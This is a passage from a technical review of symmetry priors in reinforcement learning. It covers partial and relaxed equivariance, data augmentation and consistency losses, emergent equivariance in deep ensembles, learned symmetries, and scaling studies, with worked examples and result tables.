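An extrinsic symmetry never contradicts the data, but building it in can stop a model from using a feature that makes the task easy. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with four points in three dimensions, where the sign of the third coordinate gives the label. An ordinary linear classifier needs only that sign. A linear classifier that is invariant under reflection of the third coordinate has to use the other two. In those two coordinates, the points are the corners of a square and opposite corners share a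 label. No straight line separates the two labels, so the invariant classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

The same thing happened in a version of the sorting job. The two sides of the table had different shades of grey, drawn at random from alternating bands of the greyscale. Swapping the sides produced images that never occurred in the task, so the mirror symmetry was extrinsic. The equivariant policy had to learn which shades belonged to which side, whereas the ordinary network could tell left from right directly. The equivariant policy succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%.

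#### When some actions are missing from training

All of these agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on. In *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) studied transfer by comparing three models that predict the next state: an ordinary model, a model with image-rotation symmetry built in throughout, and a hybrid called a symmetric embedding network. In the hybrid, an ordinary image network turns the picture into features and passes them to layers that are equivariant under rotation. Training the two parts together pushes the image network towards features that rotate when the objects do.

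In 3D Blocks, five blocks move on a grid that the camera views at an angle. Training included only moves up, right and down, while the test also included moves left. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the second joint's force was always positive in training but not in the test. The table gives the percentage of predictions for which the true state was the nearest match after ten steps (3D Blocks) or among the ten nearest after one step (Reacher).

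| Test | Ordinary | Image rotation built in | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Blocks | 52.3 ± 14 | 83.7 ± 36 | 99.9 ± 0.0 |
| Reacher | 86.5 ± 3.0 | 89.4 ± 11 | 90.8 ± 4.5 |

The model with built-in image rotation did very well when training included all the actions. When one action was missing from training in 3D Blocks, it did worse on average than the hybrid, though still better than the ordinary model. Its results also varied widely (±36). If that figure is a standard deviation, it would fit four perfect runs and one that scored about 18. Park and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate image symmetry does little harm on familiar data but limits extrapolation. The differences in Reacher are too small to support this.

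The 2022 robot experiments also included an agent with a symmetric embedding network, but it did worse there than the agent with built-in image rotation. The two results are compatible because one concerns return on the training task and the other concerns predictions for actions missing from training. An inaccurate symmetry can improve return on the training task and still be unreliable for predicting the effects of those missing actions.

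Park and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly an approximate symmetry can transfer. If a held-out action is a transformed copy of a training action, the model's error on it is at most its training error plus two terms, which measure how far its predictions and its encoding of the next state depart from exact symmetry. For example, if the training error is 0.05 and each term is 0.02, the error on the held-out action is at most 0.09.

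### How one obstacle spoils the values elsewhere

Many environments are symmetric except in a few places. A built-in symmetry can do harm in those places, and *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* analyses how far that harm can spread.

Suppose an agent is right in front of a wall, with the goal directly behind it. The way round takes five moves, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the agent's position is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. In the other three orientations of the same positions, there is no wall in the way. A model that averages the four orientations predicts that a step forward reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The value v then satisfies

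v = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9v,

which gives v ≈ 0.97. An agent that trusted this model would push against the wall for ever and earn nothing. A cell one step further back would also look too good, at 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.87 or more, because each value estimate builds on the next. The error fades by a factor of γ per step, so with γ close to 1 it travels a long way.

The paper puts a bound on this spread. Let ε_R be the difference between the true and averaged reward for a state and action, ε_P the total-variation distance between the true and averaged next-state probabilities, and V_max the largest possible value. The error from one update is at most

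δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P,

and the optimal values of the two problems differ by at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ.

This bound is far too loose to predict how much harm the symmetry does. In the paper's grid world, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives −0.01, and γ is 0.99. For a wall like the one above, ε_P = 0.75 and V_max = 100, so the bound is about 14,850. If episodes end at the goal, the true values lie between −1 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 2.

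The wall causes trouble partly because the agent's input in the grid world gives only the positions of the agent and the goal. If the input were a map, rotating it would also rotate the walls, and the symmetry would be extrinsic instead of incorrect.

#### Switching the symmetry off locally

The method in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* keeps two versions of the value network, one equivariant (Q_E) and one ordinary (Q_N), and switches between them:

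Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) Q_E(s, a) + λ Q_N(s, a),

where the gate λ is 0 or 1. To set the gate, the agent also trains an equivariant and an ordinary model to predict the next state. Where the symmetry holds, both can be accurate. Next to a wall, only the ordinary one can, so the two disagree. The program labels unusually large disagreements as broken symmetry, and the gate learns to predict these labels. The policy has a gate of its own, which is designed to switch to the ordinary version if any action in the current state looks suspect.

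The bound then counts only the errors the gate misses, so a perfect gate would remove the problem. In the grid world without obstacles, the gated agent did as well as a strictly equivariant one. As the researchers added obstacles, the strict agent's return fell fastest, and the gated agent did better than all the others.

The continuous tasks gave mixed results. The gated agent was clearly best with the four-legged Ant and with a robot arm that had to reach a target position and orientation, where strict agents became unstable or failed. In Swimmer, where the symmetry is almost exact, strict agents finished ahead of the gated one. In Hopper, an ordinary agent finished slightly ahead of the gated one, though it learned more slowly. On a simpler reaching task, the gated and strict agents performed about equally well.

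Setting the gate requires some advance knowledge of how much symmetry is missing. The agent did better on Ant when the program labelled only a small share of the disagreements as broken symmetry, and better on the simpler reaching task when the program labelled a larger share. The extra networks also lengthen training. If gravity or something similar breaks the symmetry everywhere, the agent mostly uses its ordinary networks and gains little. The experiments tested the agents on their training tasks, so the results show how to avoid losing return on those tasks but not how well the gated agent transfers to new ones.

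### Relaxing the symmetry everywhere

Another approach is to loosen the constraint throughout the network. Finzi, Benton and Wilson proposed residual pathway priors in 2021. These make each weight matrix the sum of an equivariant matrix and an unconstrained one, and penalise the network for relying on the second. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), this works better than the alternatives when a symmetry is approximate and does little harm when it is exact or absent.

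Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, use a relaxed group convolution, which comes from *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022). An ordinary group convolution uses one filter ψ in every orientation. The relaxed version mixes L filters, with weights that can depend on the orientation h:

Σ_l w_l(h) ψ_l(g⁻¹h).

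If the weights are the same for all orientations, the layer is exactly equivariant. With one filter and weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1.1 for the four directions, the layer responds 10% more strongly to one direction, which might suit a room with a steady draught. Training usually starts from equal weights and penalises differences between them.

Park and colleagues define an approximately invariant MDP, in which transforming states and actions together may slightly change the rewards and transitions, and analyse how these changes affect the optimal values. They report that their relaxed agents match strict ones when the symmetry is exact and do better when it is approximate. In the comparison with the gated agent, relaxed networks did only slightly better than an ordinary agent in the obstacle grid. But for the continuous tasks, that comparison used a simplified version of the method that only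 rescales each layer's outputs, so it may understate what relaxed convolutions can do.

Different kinds of asymmetry suit different repairs. McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025), in *PEnGUiN*, distinguish four:

| Kind | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Unpredictable wind | The symmetry, up to a small error |
| Subgroup | Gravity | Rotations about the vertical axis |
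| Feature-wise | A fixed obstacle | The symmetry of the features that can rotate |
| Regional | A costly area | The symmetry outside that area |

For gravity, the designer can simply use the smaller group. For the other kinds, *PEnGUiN* computes an equivariant and an ordinary update for each agent in a team and blends them:

new position = α × equivariant update + (1 − α) × ordinary update.

A small network uses each agent's input to set α, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the symmetry applies, so the symmetry can be strong in open space and weak near an obstacle. In simulated team tasks with biased sensors or areas that carry a penalty, this method did better than both strictly symmetric graph networks and ordinary ones.

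### One drone, four manoeuvres

When one policy has to learn several tasks, a symmetry may suit some of them and not others. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to hover, flip, roll and circle a target. Flipping, rolling and circling work equally well whichever compass direction the drone faces. Hovering requires a particular heading, which breaks the symmetry unless the required heading is rotated along with the scene.

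Their design has an equivariant backbone and two additions. The first, FiLM, scales and shifts the input features by amounts that depend on the command, and this can break the symmetry. A stricter variant, IFiLM, preserves it. The second addition gives the critic a separate output for each manoeuvre. The table shows success rates in per cent over 4,096 test episodes, which included faster flips and longer rolls than the drone was trained on.

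| Network | Hover | Flip | Roll | Circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone | 98.3 | 58.1 | 1.4 | 98.1 | 64.0 |
| Equivariant backbone | 81.1 | 71.5 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary, both additions | 98.6 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 99.9 | 93.1 |
| Equivariant, separate critic outputs, IFiLM | 94.9 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Equivariant, separate critic outputs, FiLM | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

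In Guo and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement over the equivariant backbone comes from handling the four tasks separately rather than from relaxing the symmetry. Adding IFiLM, which keeps the command signal symmetric, raises the average from 43.8 to 95.5. Replacing IFiLM with FiLM, which relaxes the symmetry, adds only another 3.4 points and makes flips slightly worse. The backbone's poor results are therefore weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that strict symmetry limits what a policy can express.

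It is also unclear which symmetry the backbone imposes. The policy's inputs are measured relative to the drone's body, so by the paper's equations they don't change when the whole scene turns, and the ordinary network already has the compass symmetry. The equivariant backbone also requires the command to stay the same when the target's direction relative to the drone rotates. Taken literally, this means the same command for a target straight ahead and one on the left, although the drone has to tilt differently to reach them. The high scores with IFiLM suggest that other inputs let the network distinguish these cases, but some of the plain backbone's failures may still come from an incorrect symmetry.

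## Can augmented data, more scale or learned symmetry do the same job?

Augmented data can provide most of the benefit of a built-in symmetry if the engineer knows the symmetry and the transformed copies cover the whole group. Larger networks and learned symmetries depend on the training data, so they help less with orientations missing from it.

### Two ways to use transformed copies

*Pix2Act* (2026), a method for training robots, separates two kinds of augmentation. Changing the lighting should not change the robot's action, but rotating the scene should rotate the action too. For the second kind, the programmer has to know how observations and actions transform together, and an equivariant network requires the same knowledge.

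Suppose an ordinary network f should output y for the input x. The most direct method trains it on every transformed copy:

L_data = (1/|G|) Σ_g ℓ(f(gx), gy),

where ℓ measures the error. A consistency loss trains on the original data and adds a penalty when the outputs for the copies don't match:

L_cons = ℓ(f(x), y) + β (1/|G|) Σ_g ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the right output is 1 in every orientation and the network currently outputs 0.6 for the original. L_data pulls the output for a rotated copy towards 1, while the penalty pulls it towards 0.6. The penalty therefore favours symmetry even where the network is wrong, and it also works for states in which nobody knows the right action.

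### Equivariance from many ordinary networks

An ordinary network trained on rotated copies usually learns the symmetry only approximately, and mainly near its training data. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that the average of infinitely many such networks is exactly equivariant if each is infinitely wide and trained with squared error on every transformed copy of the data under a finite group. The networks have the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. The result holds throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

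The proof uses a known formula for the average output of very wide networks after training time t:

f̄_t(x) = Σ_ij Θ(x, x_i) [Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘt))]_ij y_j.

Here x_i and y_j are the training inputs and labels, and η is the learning rate. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. The Θ inside the brackets is the table of these values for all pairs of training inputs.

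For a fully connected network, the kernel stays the same if both inputs are rotated together. Suppose a test picture has kernel values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 with the four orientations of a training picture. Rotating the test picture by a quarter turn only shifts the order of these values. All four copies of the training picture have the same label and the bracketed term treats them alike, so the prediction doesn't change. At the start of training the result is trivial, because the outputs of randomly initialised networks average to zero for every input.

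A real ensemble is finite. Gerken and Kessel show that M very wide networks come within δ of the infinite average, with probability 1 − ε, if

M > (2Σ/δ²) ln(1/(√π ε)),

where Σ is the variance of a single network's output. With Σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, an error of 0.2 takes 122 networks and an error of 0.1 takes 485.

In one experiment, the networks predicted the energy of a small magnetic lattice, which rotation leaves unchanged. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles varied across orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, and those of single networks by 82%. In another, Gerken and Kessel trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and showed them handwritten digits. No clothing label is right for a digit, so the test measured only how consistently the networks answered across orientations. With quarter turns, an ensemble of 100 gave the same answer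 in 3.85 of the four orientations on average, compared with 3.41 for a single augmented network and all four for a network with built-in symmetry. With 16 rotations, the ensemble averaged 15.24 and the network with built-in symmetry 15.08. The latter was no longer perfectly consistent because rotating an image by angles other than quarter turns blurs its pixels.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to finite-width networks trained on random batches, under conditions on the architecture and the initial weights. But for a group of four rotations, an engineer can get exact symmetry with less computation by running one network on four rotated inputs and averaging the results. The original theorem assumes a fixed training set, whereas most reinforcement-learning agents collect their own data.

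### Training on quarter turns, testing at every angle

Weltevrede and colleagues use Gerken and Kessel's result to study offline reinforcement learning, which has a fixed data set. In their two-jointed arm problem, the quarter turns between the four training positions form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group of all rotations, which the test covers.

Offline methods such as conservative Q-learning give low values to actions that the data doesn't support. This pessimism guards against overestimates, but it can break a symmetry. If the data covers different actions in different orientations, the agent learns different values for equivalent situations. Weltevrede and colleagues ask whether the amount of pessimism or its lack of symmetry harms transfer more.

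To isolate the question, they give a network a set of pessimistic values and train it to reproduce them. Let δ be the smallest gap in these values between the best action and the best wrong action. Let C₁ bound how much an infinite ensemble's values can change when the state rotates, and let C₂ bound, with probability 1 − ε, how far a single network's values lie from the ensemble's. The first theorem concerns pessimistic values that are the same in all four training orientations. It states that the network chooses an optimal action in every test context if

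δ > 2(C₁ + C₂).

If C₁ is 0.1 and C₂ is 0.05, each action's value can change by at most 0.15, so the best action still has the highest value if it started more than 0.3 above the next highest. C₁ is proportional to the distance between a test rotation and the nearest training rotation. For points in a plane, this distance is at most 0.77 with four training positions and 0.39 with eight, so denser training positions make the condition easier to meet.

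The theorem states that the pessimism can be arbitrarily large, but one step of the published proof doesn't support this. To bound C₁ independently of the pessimism, the proof assumes that a pessimistic value is never larger in absolute size than the true one. This assumption fails if, for example, a value of 1 is lowered by 10 to −9. The case for very strong pessimism therefore depends on the experiments.

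The second theorem shows that the opposite can happen in some problems. A mildly pessimistic set of values is optimal in training but fails in some test contexts, except with the same small probability ε, while a far more pessimistic but symmetric set succeeds. In the counterexample, the true values don't change when the scene turns, but the underestimates of the bad actions do. The network extends this false pattern to angles between the training positions, where a bad action ends up with the highest value. The claim that the successful set can be far more pessimistic relies on the first theorem, so the gap in that theorem's proof affects it too.

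The table shows the arm's average return in training and in the test, over 50 seeds. Pessimism is the largest amount by which any value falls below the true value.

| Pessimism | Symmetric values, training | Symmetric values, test | Asymmetric values, training | Asymmetric values, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
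| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

With symmetric values, more pessimism improves transfer, probably because it widens the gap between good and bad actions. At a pessimism of 1, both networks score a perfect 1.00 in training, but their test returns differ by 0.31. However, the symmetry is in the training values rather than the network.

#### Rotated data or a consistency loss?

Weltevrede and colleagues then trained complete offline agents on recordings from a single shoulder position and augmented the data with quarter turns. The agents used implicit Q-learning (IQL), in which the policy imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem better than average. The augmentation applied only to the policy. The table gives test returns over 20 seeds.

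| Recordings | None | Rotated data | Rotated data, original weights | Consistency in last hidden layer | Consistency in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

"Original weights" means the agent judged each action from the unrotated state. With expert recordings, all four kinds of augmentation work well. With mixed recordings, rotated data doubles the return from 0.34 to 0.68, and a consistency loss on the output raises it to 0.96. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the difference to this loss prioritising symmetry over accuracy. Penalising differences in the last hidden layer works less well because the output layer never trains on rotated states and can still break the symmetry. A second offline algorithm gave similar results.

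The experiment compares only forms of augmentation, so it doesn't show whether a consistency loss can match an equivariant architecture. It also assumes the designer already knows the symmetry, and it uses only one environment.

### Augmentation against built-in averaging

*Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (Theile, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares augmentation with an exactly symmetric policy. The agent steers a drone over a grid map. The drone has to see every target cell with its camera, avoid obstacles, recharge when necessary and land at the end.

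The agents learn with PPO, which makes augmentation difficult. PPO weights each experience by the ratio π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), which equals 1 before the first update. The obvious way to add augmentation is to replace the numerator with π_new(ga | gs). Suppose g turns the maze so that moving up becomes moving right, and the agent moves up with probability 0.5 in the original maze but right with probability 0.1 in the turned one. The ratio then starts at 0.2, although the policy hasn't changed. If the policy were already equivariant, the ratio would be correct, but the extra term would add nothing.

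Theile and colleagues avoid this in two ways. One agent plays on all four rotations of each training map, so all its data are genuine. Another applies equitune's averaging over the four rotations throughout training instead of to a finished network, so every update uses all four orientations. They call this an equivariant ensemble, although it is a single network run four times. They also tested a consistency penalty that pulls the network's output in each orientation towards this average.

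All agents trained for 100 million steps on ten maps, with random target zones. The table averages three agents of each kind. "Steps" is the length of their routes compared with a hand-written method's, so lower is better, and "coverage" is the share of target cells seen on ten new maps.

| Agent | Training maps, steps | Rotated maps, solved | Rotated maps, steps | New maps, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
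| Ordinary | −22% | 58% | +26% | 0.71 |
| Rotated training maps | −15% | 100% | −14% | 0.84 |
| Averaged policy | −22% | 100% | −23% | 0.86 |
| Consistency penalty | −24% | 100% | −19% | 0.79 |
| Averaged policy with penalty | −28% | 100% | −28% | 0.78 |

Every agent solved all its tasks on the training maps. The averaged policy matched the ordinary agent's route length there, but it did much better on rotated maps and covered 15 percentage points more of the new ones. In this experiment, exact symmetry improved transfer, even beyond the training orbits, without measurably changing final training performance. It also sped up training, so the return would have differed at an earlier point.

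The agent with rotated training maps did nearly as well on new maps as the averaged policy, and the difference of 0.02 is no larger than the variation between agents. But its routes were longer, probably because it had to learn 40 seemingly unrelated maps in the same number of steps. It trained for 24 hours and the averaged policy for 60, so augmentation might have caught up given equal computing time.

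When Theile and colleagues added the consistency penalty to the averaged policy, routes on the training maps improved, but coverage of new maps fell from 0.86 to 0.78. They suspect that the agent specialised in its ten training maps. Halfway through training, its routes on those maps were longer, but its coverage of the new maps was slightly better, at 0.80. With the penalty alone, the policy was only nearly equivariant. The penalty was the weaker method for transfer in the path planner but the best one for the offline arm. The two losses aren't identical, and the arm's test contexts were all rotations of its training contexts, while the new maps weren't rotations of the training maps.

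### Do agents find symmetries by themselves?

Agents that learned symmetries during ordinary training would not need them built in. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, looked for learned symmetries inside trained networks. Their maze, modelled on a labyrinth for mice, had six left-or-right choices on the way to a goal. They trained one network with DQN, which estimates the value of actions, and another with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both solved the maze.

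For every pair of positions, the researchers measured how similar the network's internal activity was. The DQN network had similar activity for positions that an MDP homomorphism treats as equivalent, while the PPO network had similar activity for positions that share an optimal action. These two groupings overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4% are equivalent under the homomorphism and 30% share an optimal action, but only 5% of the pairs that share an action are also equivalent. A third algorithm, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current play as PPO does, gave the same result as DQN, so the learning objective seems to matter more than how the agent collects its data.

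DQN may have learned less about symmetry than this suggests, because equivalent positions in this maze also have equal values. A network that only tracked the distance to the goal would show the same pattern. In CartPole and Pong, DQN showed similar but weaker signs of mirror symmetry, and PPO showed none in either.

Halvagal and colleagues also trained agents on one Atari game and then on another. Over the first 20 million steps of the new game, earlier training mostly helped DQN but either didn't help PPO or made it worse. The largest gain was from Space Invaders to Breakout, which both have left-right symmetry. The clear failure was from Space Invaders to Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry. This is only a correlation, because there were three seeds and DQN and PPO differ in many ways. The experiment also tested whether agents learned faster, not whether they transferred zero-shot. The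 training data also included both sides of the maze. When Theile and colleagues left the rotated maps out of training, their ordinary PPO agent failed on 42% of the tasks on those maps.

### Learning how an image should transform

When a camera views a table from an angle, the designer may know the symmetry group but not how it acts on the images. *MIRROR* learns this from recorded transitions, each with an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward.

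One network compresses each image to 16 numbers. Other networks map these numbers and the action into coordinates where a simple fixed formula performs a rotation, then map the result back. A discriminator learns to distinguish the transformed transitions from real ones, while the mapping networks learn to produce transitions it can't distinguish. Penalties encourage a rotation of zero degrees to change nothing, two successive rotations to match their combination, and a reverse rotation to undo the original. Another penalty discourages the trivial solution of leaving every transition unchanged.

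The researchers then trained policies by imitation on four simulated tasks. Every policy except the ordinary one averaged its outputs over 16 transformations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Drawer opening | Drawer closing | Cube dropping | Hammer lifting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Hand-designed image rotation | 64.7 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
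| LaLiGAN (earlier discovery method) | 65.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 71.2 |
| *MIRROR* | 71.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.1 |

Averaging alone doesn't explain *MIRROR*'s gain, because the other two methods averaged over just as many transformations and did worse than the ordinary policy. As the number of transformations rose from two to 16, *MIRROR* improved from 80.2% to 85.1%, while LaLiGAN got worse, which fits its much larger errors when one turn follows another. The hand-designed rotation scored only 1.2 points below the ordinary policy, mostly because of drawer opening, so it is weak evidence that an inexact symmetry does harm on average.

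*MIRROR* is a seriously limited substitute for a built-in prior, because the designer must still name the symmetry group and the recordings must already vary along it. If every scene has the same orientation, the discriminator has no rotated scenes to compare with, and the learned transformation may end up changing nothing. An exact prior is most valuable in this situation. The experiments measured success on the tasks in the recordings, so they don't test transfer to unseen orientations.

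### Does scale make the prior unnecessary?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge in the long run. AlphaFold 3, a leading model of protein structure, supports this view because its designers chose a network without built-in rotation symmetry.

"Scale" can mean a larger network, more data or more computation, and each has a different effect. Enlarging a network adds no information about orientations missing from its data. In the block-pushing task PushT, *Certified World Models* (2026) found that an ordinary model's ten-step prediction error was 1.84 to 2.75 times as high on orientations it hadn't seen in training as on those it had. Training on rotated copies brought the ratio to between 0.93 and 1.02, but adding parameters without new data didn't close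 the gap. Hongbo Wang's augmented world models also needed copies from the whole symmetry group.

More data can help networks learn symmetry if the data vary in the right way. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) finds that ordinary networks become more equivariant with more samples of turbulent flow, even without added rotations. The effect is stronger in the middle of the channel than near its wall. For image models, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that model size, data and training methods reduced equivariance errors more than blur pooling did. But the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew on out-of-distribution images.

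The effect of computation is easiest to see with a scaling law. In many problems, a model's error L falls with training computation C roughly as

L = F × C^(−γ).

A symmetry prior could lower F, which gives the same proportional advantage at every scale, or raise the exponent γ, which makes the advantage grow with scale. For example, if two models start with the same error and have exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, a thousandfold increase in computation reduces their errors to 25% and 13% of the starting value. If Sutton's argument applied to symmetry, the advantage would instead shrink with scale.

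Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on colliding three-dimensional objects. They trained an ordinary transformer and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, using compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget. It also did better when data were scarce, but training the ordinary transformer on augmented data closed this gap after enough passes.

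However, Brehmer and colleagues report that two models using the same number of arithmetic operations could differ in running time by as much as a factor of ten, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware inefficiently. If both models had been trained for the same number of hours, the ordinary transformer might therefore have reached a lower error.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured compute in hours as well as operations. They trained models on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on each atom. By both measures, models with more expressive built-in rotation symmetry had larger exponents, so their lead grew with scale. Adding a loss on randomly rotated copies didn't give the same benefit. Averaging the ordinary model's predictions over rotations lowered F but left γ unchanged.

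These models differed in more than their symmetry, so the cause of the larger exponents is less certain. The best evidence is that one equivariant architecture's exponent improved when the researchers let it use more detailed directional features, but every version of that architecture was equivariant. Ordinary transformers, the usual choice for very large models, were left out of the comparison because they were unstable in this task.

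Within the tested range, the advantage stayed constant in one study and grew in the other. Both studies use supervised learning, with a correct answer for every example and an exact symmetry. A reinforcement-learning agent has to find its rewards, so a symmetry prior may also affect which data it collects. The agent's designer can often generate new levels too, and these may teach it more than rotated copies of old ones.

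Reinforcement learning lacks a scaling study that trains ordinary, augmented and equivariant agents at several network sizes and on several numbers of levels. Scale could remove the equivariant agents' advantage on transformed copies of training levels but not on new levels, or the reverse.
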